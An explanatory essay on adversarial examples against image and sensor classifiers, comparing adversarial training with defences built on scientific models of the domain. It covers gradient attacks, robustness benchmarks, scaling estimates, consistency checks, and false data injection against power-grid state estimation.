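# Defending against adversarial examples with scientific models of the application domain

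## What are adversarial examples, and what makes a defence model-based?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong output, even though the right answer has not changed. In the standard illustration, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti. A person can still read the sign, but the image classifier under attack classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory picture, and the attack still worked in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

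Adversarial examples predate modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them to spam filters that researchers evaded in 2004, and to two groups that in 2013 independently worked out how to compute them using calculus. Speech recognisers, video classifiers and malware detectors have since proved vulnerable too. Most defences learn what to resist from data, either more training examples or simulated attacks. A model-based defence uses a domain model, an explicit and checkable account of how inputs in the application arise, how they change, how people perceive them or how they relate to one another. This account does not depend on the classifier's training. Examples include the geometry of a camera lens and the limits of human hearing.

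The stop sign example is a useful illustration, but it is weak evidence of danger on the road. Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers they had built themselves, which labelled 91% and 95.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Both worked on pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas vehicles more commonly use object detectors, which must also find the sign in the scene. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites several works in which altered road signs posed no threat to detectors, but notes that other attacks do fool them.

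### How an attacker finds the change

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input $x$ (for a picture, the list of pixel brightnesses), computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, illustrates this with the textbook task of telling salmon from sea bass by lightness and width. Each fish is a point on a plane, training draws a line between the two clouds of points, and a new fish gets the label of the side it falls on. Classifying road signs works the same way, except that the space has thousands of dimensions and a deep neural network draws a much more crooked boundary.

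The network learns to recognise a stop sign from labelled pictures, without being given a definition. Training computes a loss on these pictures, a number that is large when the network favours the wrong class. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each weight to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise. Training moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction, then repeats the process.

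An attacker runs the same calculus on the other variable. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker asks how the loss changes with each pixel, then pushes every pixel in the direction that makes the loss go up:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $y$ the right label, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the size of the change to the input. This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small steps and after each one brings the result back within any limit on the attack.

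A faint change to a picture can be enough because its small effects on a model's score can add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), where each number is between 0 and 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If every number shifts by 0.03, up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017. If the direction of each shift instead matches the sign of its weight, all the effects add up and the score moves by 0.92, about fifty-five times as far. The one-step attack treats a deep network as a weighted sum near $x$, although the network is not one.

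An attacker does not need access to the model's weights. NIST describes attacks that only query the system and observe its outputs, and others that compute the change to the input on a substitute network and then apply it to the target.

### What a defence promises, and against whom

Calling a defence "robust" is meaningful only if we specify what it is robust to. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Attackers' goals differ by application. For example, a malware author wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless, and gains nothing if a harmless file is classified as malicious.

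Carlini and colleagues follow an old rule of cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like the key to a cipher, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. This rule is especially demanding for model-based defences, because the domain model is often textbook physics, which the attacker can also learn.

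The statement of what the attacker can change yields the perturbation set, the collection of altered versions of an input that the defence is meant to withstand. For pictures researchers usually limit the largest change to any pixel. With $\delta$ for the change, the limit reads

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

so every pixel may move, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The appeal is practical. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the altered picture certainly keeps its true label, and nobody has to look at it and label it again. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls this a toy game for basic research and warns that real attacks will fall outside it. The stickers on the stop sign do: they change a small part of the picture by a lot. He would also drop the requirement that the change be small, or even that there be a clean original, and count any input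 designed to cause a mistake. Carlini and colleagues accept that the pixel limit matches real threats poorly but still find it useful, since a classifier that fails even there will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic rules.

An attack written before a defence existed is a poor test of that defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set the usual standard, which is to use an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is fully specified and using everything known about it. An adaptive attacker against a model-based defence therefore knows the domain model and searches for inputs that satisfy it. Attempting an adaptive evaluation does not guarantee a good test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks.

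Results come as two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when nobody attacks. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under the strongest attack tried, so a better attack found later can only lower it. Sotgiu recommends plotting robust accuracy against increasing $\epsilon$. With no limit on $\epsilon$, an attacker can replace the picture with one of another class, so the curve must eventually reach zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist, and the plotted accuracy overstates how robust the defence is.

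Certified robustness does not depend on the attacker's skill, because it is a proof that no input in a stated perturbation set changes the classifier's output. NIST names randomised smoothing and formal verification as two main methods. Randomised smoothing repeatedly adds random noise to the input and returns the most common answer, which yields a guarantee against changes up to a certain overall (Euclidean) size. Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic directly and requires a great deal of computation for large networks. In both cases the proof covers only the stated set, so a certificate against small pixel changes does not cover stickers.

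### Adversarial training, and the gap in its formula

The standard data-driven defence is adversarial training: attack the classifier while it is still learning, and train it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

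In the inner maximisation, the attack finds the change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer minimisation chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the average of this worst loss, over pictures drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, as small as possible. In practice, the training program alters each batch of pictures using projected gradient descent, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered pictures.

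If the loss under the worst permitted change were tiny for every picture, no permitted change could fool the classifier. Training only approximates this because it isn't guaranteed to find the worst change.

The formula does not specify $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues say that for images it should capture perceptual similarity, use the pixel limit as a workable choice, and name better notions of similarity as a direction for research. So even this defence rests on a claim about its domain, though the claim contains very little domain knowledge, since the same limit would serve for a road sign, a handwritten digit or a photograph of a dog. Outside images, the claim can be wrong. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* that an attacker on a computer network cannot change certain fields of a message, because the altered message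 would be malformed and the attack would fail. Carlini and colleagues note that for malware, the size of the change may hardly matter as long as the program still does its damage.

### Four kinds of domain model, on one road sign

A richer model of the domain can describe how inputs vary, how they arise, how people perceive them, or which relations hold between measurements or labels. A defence can use this model during training, inside the classifier, as a filter before the classifier, or as a check after it.

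*How inputs vary.* As a car approaches, the sign grows in the picture, tilts and changes brightness. Projective geometry gives exactly how a flat octagon deforms when the camera moves. Write $T(x, \varphi)$ for the same scene under conditions $\varphi$, where $\varphi$ might hold the viewing angle, the distance and the strength of the light. $T$ is a model of variation, and its natural place is in training. The inner search of the formula becomes

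$$\max_{\varphi \in \Phi} L\big(\theta, T(x, \varphi), y\big)$$

with $\Phi$ for the range of conditions that the defender expects. The classifier then learns from the worst angle and light in that range, where ordinary adversarial training would have given it the worst speckle. Wet glass and fog have no formula as tidy as the one for a tilted octagon.

A model-based defence can build knowledge of how inputs arise into the classifier. A stop sign, for example, is a flat plate of known shape and paint, lit from somewhere and seen through a lens. For every sign in the catalogue, the program finds the pose and lighting that would make that sign look most like the picture, then picks the sign that leaves the least unexplained. Such a program is called a generative classifier. If an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign to make it pass for a 45 speed limit sign, the hypothesis "red octagon" should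 leave only the stickers unexplained, while "white rectangle with a 45 on it" should leave nearly everything except the stickers unexplained. However, an adaptive attacker will look for stickers that change which hypothesis fits best.

*How people perceive inputs.* Normal human eyesight resolves detail down to roughly a sixtieth of a degree, which is about 9 millimetres at 30 metres. A filter in front of the classifier could blur away anything finer, on the grounds that no driver needs it to read the sign. This might remove faint pixel noise, but it would leave the stickers, which people can easily see. Goodfellow warns that researchers have repeatedly proposed filters that imitate sight more loosely, by cropping the picture or mimicking the fovea (the sharp centre of the eye), and that attackers who know about these filters get past them.

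A model of the domain can specify which relations must hold. For example, American stop signs are red octagons and speed-limit signs are white rectangles. If the classifier also outputs shape, a consistency check on its outputs can reject the pair "Speed Limit 45" and "octagon". Physics also gives relations between measurements. In a simple camera, the width of the sign in the picture is $w = fW/d$, where $f$ is the focal length, $W$ the true width and $d$ the distance, so the width must double as the distance falls from 40 metres to 20 metres. A false image fed straight into the camera's data stream could break this physical invariant, but the stickered sign would still pass the check because it is a real sign at a real distance.

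The same kind of knowledge can be used in different parts of a defence. Sotgiu writes rules between labels in formal logic, such as that every cat is an animal. Sotgiu uses these rules during training to penalise outputs that break them, and after training to reject inputs whose outputs still do. Similarly, knowledge of perception can be used to define the perturbation set or to build a filter.

### Stated or learned

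"Model-based" in the literature often covers something quite different. Consider a water tank with sensors, and an attacker who wants it to overflow unnoticed. Conservation of water gives

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

where $h$ is the water level, $A$ the floor area of the tank and $q$ the flow in and out. A monitor could compare each new level reading with this prediction and raise an alarm when the two drift apart. Zizzo and colleagues built a monitor with exactly that job on data from a water-treatment testbed, but their prediction came from a neural network that they had trained on records of normal operation.

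The equation in the first monitor is a model stated from prior science, while the network in the other is a learned model. An engineer can check the equation with a tape measure and a flow meter, and it holds at water levels that nobody ever recorded. What the network has learned depends on the records, nobody can inspect it line by line, and an attacker can follow its gradients. Zizzo and colleagues, attacking with full knowledge of the network and the tank, hid an overflow by falsifying the reported valve and pump settings. An attacker can also fool the equation this way by controlling enough of the reported settings to make the water balance come out right. But with the equation, a defender can work out in advance which readings an attacker would have to control.

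The same distinction applies to image defences. Sotgiu describes a family of defences that learn from the training pictures what natural pictures look like, replace each incoming picture with the nearest one that fits, and then classify the result. These defences do contain an account of how inputs arise, but they learn it from data, so any flaw in the data carries over into the account.

Many defences combine explicitly stated knowledge with data, and so do attacks. Eykholt and colleagues optimised a sticker pattern to work across many views. They produced some views with stated operations such as cropping and brightening, and photographed others from different distances and angles because they feared that synthetic changes would miss physical effects. In Sotgiu's defence, a person writes the rule that a cat is an animal, while a network learns to recognise "cat" and "animal". An attacker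 who controls both outputs can satisfy the rule with a false pair of labels.

We can sort such hybrids by asking which of their parts someone could write down and check without seeing the training data. An equation can still count as stated if it contains a few measured constants, such as the floor area of the tank.

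## Why not simply train on more data and more attacks?

Adversarial training requires no knowledge of physics or optics and no expert in the application, and it has outlasted nearly all other defenses. Anyone who proposes a domain model therefore has to explain which problems larger networks, more images and stronger simulated attacks would leave unsolved.

### What happened to the other defences

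In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient that an attack follows. A typical design puts a filter $g$ in front of the classifier $f$. If $g$ rounds its input or jumps between values, its derivative is zero or undefined, so projected gradient descent has no useful gradient to follow.

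But the filter is supposed to return almost the same picture that it receives. So the attacker runs the picture through $g$ as usual and, when computing the gradient, pretends that $g$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. With this trick and two related ones, the three researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Without the adversarial training that some inventors had added, six of the seven kept an accuracy of 9% or less. The two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients were forms of adversarial training. The plain version, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

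Researchers then got better at testing, but their defences still failed. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers tried an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet most of the thirteen defences they broke ended up no more accurate under attack than a baseline classifier. One of these, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input alters which outputs are kept, so the result changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless to an attacker. Other search methods still find inputs that the network gets wrong.

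This helps the case for domain models less than it seems to, because the thirteen defences included a generative classifier and a defence that checks speech for consistency over time, both closely related to defences that use a domain model. The record is a reason to doubt any defence, whatever its design, whose only evidence is that some attack failed. Adversarial training kept much of its accuracy under the same tests, which is a good reason to keep using it.

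### Where adversarial training stands

*RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* introduced a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry. Its busiest track uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, frog and ship. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the clean pictures correctly, but 0.00% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under attack, and by late 2020 the best entry had reached 65.87%.

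The best score is now about ten points higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean pictures. That network uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that adds a filter before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. The filter removes small variations around a feature's average value that an attacker might otherwise exploit. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead gives the top rank to a network that scores 73.71%, but the difference is less than two points.

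All 98 networks in Bunzel's catalogue for this track date from 2018 to 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting entries. The best listed network still misclassifies a quarter of the attacked pictures, even though researchers regard the task as a toy problem.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same design, where published results allowed it. On average, the adversarially trained ones scored lower by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in a hundred classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The CIFAR-100 figure comes from only ten networks.

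### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to work out how far scale alone could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, all with adversarial training. They then fitted a formula to the results. For training pictures of perfect quality it reads

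$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither reduces $E$.

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into accuracy and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Simulating attacks accounts for part of this, since the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

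The formula has had some practical success. It implied that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on that advice with the same computing budget, beat the previous best network of 267 million weights by about a point. The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations is much less reliable. The researchers' largest run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates the curve by about nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method would change the constants. The researchers call for better algorithms and network designs instead of more scale.

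People are supposed to be immune to these attacks, so the ceiling at 90% needs explaining. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 therefore labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. By the study's criteria, 727 of them no longer recognisably showed the labelled class. Assuming people would get all the other test pictures right, their average accuracy comes to 90.46%. The network scored 73.71%, which puts it about 17 points behind people, rather than the 26 points it would trail if they scored perfectly. The study is tiny, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people, but it suggests that part of the missing accuracy is due to faults in the test.

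Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the gap to people differently. They asked how large a set of pictures a network accepts as, say, a cat. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until the network was 90% sure that it saw a cat, and repeated this from many starting points. Then they estimated in how many directions the resulting pictures vary, using

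$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th of the perpendicular directions that best describe the spread. If the pictures vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ equals $k$.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10. The images that an ordinary network assigned to one class had a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. The images it classifies as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of images, and most of them look like noise to people. A picture of a dog is then never far from one that the network classifies as a cat. Across eighteen networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimensions. Adversarial training had lowered the dimension, but even the most robust networks were at about 250, roughly twenty-five times the value for real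 photographs.

Part of that correlation may come from the method. If a small change to noise is enough to make a network classify it as a cat, the final images keep the spread of the noise they started from, so $d$ is automatically high.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained on a massive set of captioned images. Its value exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave nearly the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". Training on that much ordinary data did not bring CLIP's categories close to human ones. But CLIP had no adversarial training, so we can't tell from this result what simulated attacks at the same scale would achieve.

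### Robust learning can need far more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust accuracy can require much more data than clean accuracy. In one of their settings, a single labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

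A calculation shows how a learner uses the extra examples. Suppose an input has 10,000 features. For one class, each feature has a mean of either +1 or −1, and for the other class the signs are reversed. Every feature also has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner has to discover the signs. It multiplies each training example by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results, and uses the averages as weights.

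With one example, each weight consists of a true part of size 1 and noise of typical size 5, so about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. Clean accuracy is still above 99.9%, because the true parts add up to about 10,000, while the noise largely cancels and typically changes the total by only about 2,600. Suppose an attacker shifts every feature by 0.5 in whichever direction favors the wrong class. Each shift reduces the total in proportion to the size of the feature's weight, even if that weight is mostly noise. The average size is about 4, so the attack reduces the total by about 10,000 × 0.5 × 4 = 20,000, twice the signal, and accuracy drops almost to zero. The learner needs about ten examples before the noise in the weights is small enough for 99% accuracy under the same attack.

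*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. It finds that robust classifiers need more training examples than standard ones, and that the number needed rises with the number of features. It also warns that most of the proofs assume very simple artificial data and that most of the experiments use only images.

They also report that some kinds of data need fewer examples than others, and a domain model could help here. If the defender knows that every feature is exactly +1 or −1 before any attack, the classifier can round each feature to the nearer value, which undoes any shift smaller than 1 without extra examples. Real inputs rarely have such a simple structure. Artificial images have also become easy to produce, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on hundreds of millions of them. The argument for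 using a domain model is stronger for something like a rare industrial fault, where nobody has enough data to train a good generator of artificial examples.

### Features that predict well and flip easily

More data will not help if relying on the wrong patterns improves a network's accuracy on that data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) altered training pictures so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. Yet a second network trained only on this set classified unaltered pictures well above chance. The faint patterns that the attack added must therefore also occur in natural pictures and help to predict their labels.

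The wrong labels came from the first network, so the second probably copied what the first had learned. But the copied patterns still worked on natural pictures, and people cannot see them.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a small mathematical example of such features in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In a version with specific numbers, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and one stable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another ten thousand features are weak, each with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1. Any one of them gives the right label only about 51% of the time.

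Averaging 10,000 independent weak features divides the standard deviation by 100, so the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01. The average has the correct sign unless it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is 99.87%. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1, the mean becomes $-0.03y$ and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the stable feature, which is +1 or −1, so that feature's accuracy stays at 95%.

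The table gives the accuracy of four ways of weighting these features when the attacker can shift every feature, including the stable one, by the amount shown.

| Classifier | No shift | Shift of 0.02 | Shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 84% | 0.13% |
| Best mix if nobody attacks | 99.95% | 92% | 0.5% |
| Best mix for shifts up to 0.02 | 99.7% | 96% | 5% |
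| Stable feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training tends to produce the result in the second row, and more data only makes that more likely, because the weak features are more predictive than the stable feature on clean inputs. Adversarial training can find the stable feature. If it permits shifts of 0.03 or more, the attacker can cancel or reverse every weak feature, so the best choice is to ignore them all.

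But someone has to supply that number. A defender who permits shifts of only 0.02 gets the results in the third row, with excellent accuracy in the defender's own tests but very poor accuracy when a real attacker manages 0.06. Permitting shifts of 1 or more lets the simulated attack erase the stable feature too, which leaves nothing to learn. Training at several settings would show how much accuracy each one loses, but not how far an attacker can actually push the features. That depends on facts about the application, such as who can touch a sensor and how far its reading can move before something else reveals the tampering.

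One correct number would be enough for the defender in this example, so it doesn't show that a defender needs an elaborate domain model. The example is also deliberately simple, in that a single limit happens to separate the trustworthy feature from all the others.

### Which changes keep the right answer the same?

With real pictures, no single limit on pixel changes separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. A limit of 8/255 excludes a slight rotation of a stop sign, which changes many pixels a lot but not what the picture shows. It also allows changes that do alter the right answer, as the 727 pictures in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest. In 39% of those, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the picture into a convincing image of another animal or vehicle.

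This second error can do harm. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that a classifier trained to ignore every change within a limit will also ignore some that matter. For example, in a small, blurred picture of a 30 speed-limit sign, a few faint marks might turn the 3 into an 8. A classifier trained to ignore all faint marks will still read 30. An attacker can therefore change what the sign means without changing the classifier's output. In such a case, more adversarial training with the same limit makes the classifier worse.

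Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and they ask for attacks that keep the label valid. Building such an attack requires knowing which changes to a picture of a horse leave it a picture of a horse. People can judge this picture by picture, as the three team members did, but not for the millions of altered pictures that adversarial training generates. Geometry can describe the effect of a change of camera angle, and training on models of variation uses this directly, but there is no equation for when a blurry horse becomes a deer.

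Attackers can also ignore the limit on the size of changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that research on tiny changes had seldom described a realistic attacker who would need to keep them tiny. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take the sign down, and a spammer can write a new message. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages just by talking to it.

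This counts against pixel limits but doesn't support any particular domain model. A model of viewing angle and daylight describes roads much better than a pixel limit does, but it also leaves out stickers entirely. Such a model is useful only if it covers what attackers can do as well as natural variation, which is a demanding requirement.

### Artefacts and scientific trust

Ilyas and colleagues found features that people can't see but that predict the answer. Anyone who uses neural networks in science has to work out whether such a pattern is a discovery or an error.

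It may be an artefact, a regular pattern that comes from the way an instrument processes a signal rather than directly from the object, like flare in a camera lens. Artefacts can be misleading or useful, depending on whether anyone understands them. A listener who has never heard of the Doppler effect might conclude that a train changes its note as it passes, while astronomers use the effect to measure how fast stars move. Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these patterns to the step that enlarged the image and largely removed them by replacing that step.

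On this view, it is unsafe to either discard or trust the features people can't see until a theory explains where they come from. Some might be real regularities that human senses miss, and a defence that suppresses everything people can't see would lose them, which is a particular problem for defences built on human perception. The argument supports explicit, checkable accounts in general, but it requires an account of the network as well as the world, and a domain model describes only the world.

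The astrophysicist David Hogg (2022) goes further in *epistemology and adversarial attacks*. He writes that machine learning's only standard of truth is performance on a finite set of held-out test data, usually drawn from the same source as the training data, whereas scientific theories have to meet a very different standard. A company may regard a successful attack as a curiosity, but Hogg thinks that in many parts of natural science it invalidates the method completely, because it shows that the method is not doing what its users expect.

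Hogg makes this claim in a single paragraph of a research blog, and it seems too strong for some uses. An astronomer who wants to roughly sort a million galaxy images, and who checks a random sample by hand, can use a network that an attacker could fool. The claim is much more convincing when scientists use a network to draw conclusions about objects unlike those in the test set. A good test score then does little to rule out errors, and a successful attack is direct evidence that the network relies on something other than the quantity of interest.

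### The case for scale, and for leaving the classifier alone

The history of artificial intelligence gives a strong reason to doubt this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, programs built on experts' understanding had an early advantage but later lost to search or learning on a larger scale.

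The leaderboard fits that story quite well. The rise from 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10 came largely from larger networks, more data and better training recipes, and it didn't require a scientific model of the objects in the images. Advocates of domain models can't point to comparable progress. If someone finds a more efficient training method, the estimate of $10^{30}$ operations could prove much too high.

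Scale helps least with choosing the perturbation set, the problem that the ten-thousand-feature example isolates. More computing power helps solve the min-max problem of adversarial training once someone has specified the set, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen set. The rising scores on RobustBench show progress against one fixed set. Supporters of scale can argue that a large enough system could also learn the set from videos of real scenes or records of real attacks. That may work for changes in weather and lighting, where examples are plentiful, but future attacks are harder to learn because attackers can choose changes that appear in no record.

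A different objection is that most organisations shouldn't be paying for a robust classifier in the first place. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the cost of attacks with the cost of lower everyday accuracy. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. If every mistake costs the same, the two classifiers break even when

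$$z = pA$$

When the standard classifier is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust classifier is worth having only if its clean accuracy is at least 94.05%.

Bunzel's figures make this trade-off look worse. Suppose a classifier is ordinarily 96% accurate and robust training lowers that by 7.9 points, the average loss on CIFAR-10. If all mistakes did equal harm, attacks would have to make up more than 8% of inputs to justify the loss. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the robust classifier is the better choice only when a successful attack does about ninety times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be true for a car at a junction or a large bank transfer, but it is unlikely for a program that sorts holiday photographs. The calculation also favours the robust classifier, because it assumes that attacked inputs are no harder for it than any others.

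Raff and colleagues therefore recommend that most firms first look for protection in the design of the whole system, outside the classifier. A bank could, for instance, hold unusually large transfers for a day even if its fraud detector doesn't flag them. This is a serious objection to adversarial training as a default. It applies less to domain models, because some of them also work outside the classifier. A consistency check, for example, leaves the classifier unchanged, and its drawback is false alarms on genuine inputs.

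## What must a domain model contain to work as a defence?

A consistency check compares a reading with what the domain model predicts and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$|\text{reading} - \text{prediction}| > \tau$$

The requirements for a domain model follow from the ways in which this test can go wrong:

- The model must cover the genuine inputs that the system meets in use, or the check will reject them.
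- The defender must know how large the model's errors usually are, in order to choose a $\tau$ that keeps false alarms tolerable.
- The model must tie what the attacker can change to something that the attacker can't change. Otherwise the attacker can shift the reading and the prediction together.
- The prediction must be ready before the system acts on the input.
- Engineers must be able to test the model against the world and update it when the world changes.

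Much the same applies to a domain model used in training or inside the classifier, although the damage differs. For example, training on viewing angles that never occur on a road may lower clean accuracy, but it doesn't trigger false alarms.

### Coverage and error

Stop signs are red octagons in the United States but red triangles in Japan, so a car that enforced the American rule in Tokyo would reject every genuine stop sign. Equations have similar gaps. The water balance for a tank leaves out rain, so if the tank is open, a downpour raises the level without any metered inflow and sets off the alarm.

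An engineer can add a term for rain to the model. But the check must then accept any otherwise unexplained rise in water level that rain could have caused, and an attacker can hide a slow inflow of that size. Accounting for more conditions generally makes a check less strict.

The threshold $\tau$ involves a similar trade-off. Suppose honest errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a reading arrives every five minutes. With $\tau = 1.96\sigma$, 5% of honest readings trigger an alarm, which is about fourteen false alarms a day. With $\tau = 3.29\sigma$, the rate falls to 0.1%, or about two a week, but an attacker can shift a reading two-thirds further before the alarm sounds.

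The false-alarm rate does not show how many attacks will get through, because it measures errors that occur by chance and an attacker chooses the error.

### False readings that obey the law

Power grids show what happens when the attacker can change everything that a check compares. A control centre collects readings from meters across the grid and uses them to estimate the grid's state, meaning the voltages and flows at every point. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use,

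$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ the list of $n$ unknown quantities, $e$ the meter noise, and $H$ a table of numbers that follows from the wiring and the electrical properties of the lines. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings can contradict one another. The computer finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits them best by least squares, and raises an alarm when the remaining mismatch, the residual $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$, exceeds $\tau$.

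Take a junction where two lines bring power in and one line carries it away. The two incoming flows are unknown. Two meters read them directly and a third reads their sum:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The readings (2, 3, 5) fit perfectly. The readings (2, 3, 7) don't, and the closest fit is flows of 2.67 and 3.67, which would give readings of (2.67, 3.67, 6.33). Each meter is then off by 0.67, and the residual is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.67^2} \approx 1.15$. If each meter has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of about 0.2 gives a 5% false alarm rate, so this error is easy to detect.

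Now suppose the true readings are (2, 3, 5) and an attacker adds (1, 1, 2), so the control centre receives (3, 4, 7). All three readings are false, but the residual is zero because 3 + 4 = 7. The added error also satisfies the law that the third reading equals the sum of the other two.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in any grid under the linear model (a first version of the paper appeared in 2009). If the attacker picks any false shift $c$ in the state and adds $Hc$ to the readings, the estimate moves by exactly $c$ and the residual becomes

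$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is what it was before the attack. The shift can be as large as the attacker likes. Engineers already had several methods for finding bad readings, including groups of related bad readings, but Liu and colleagues point out that all of them relied on the same residual to notice that something was wrong.

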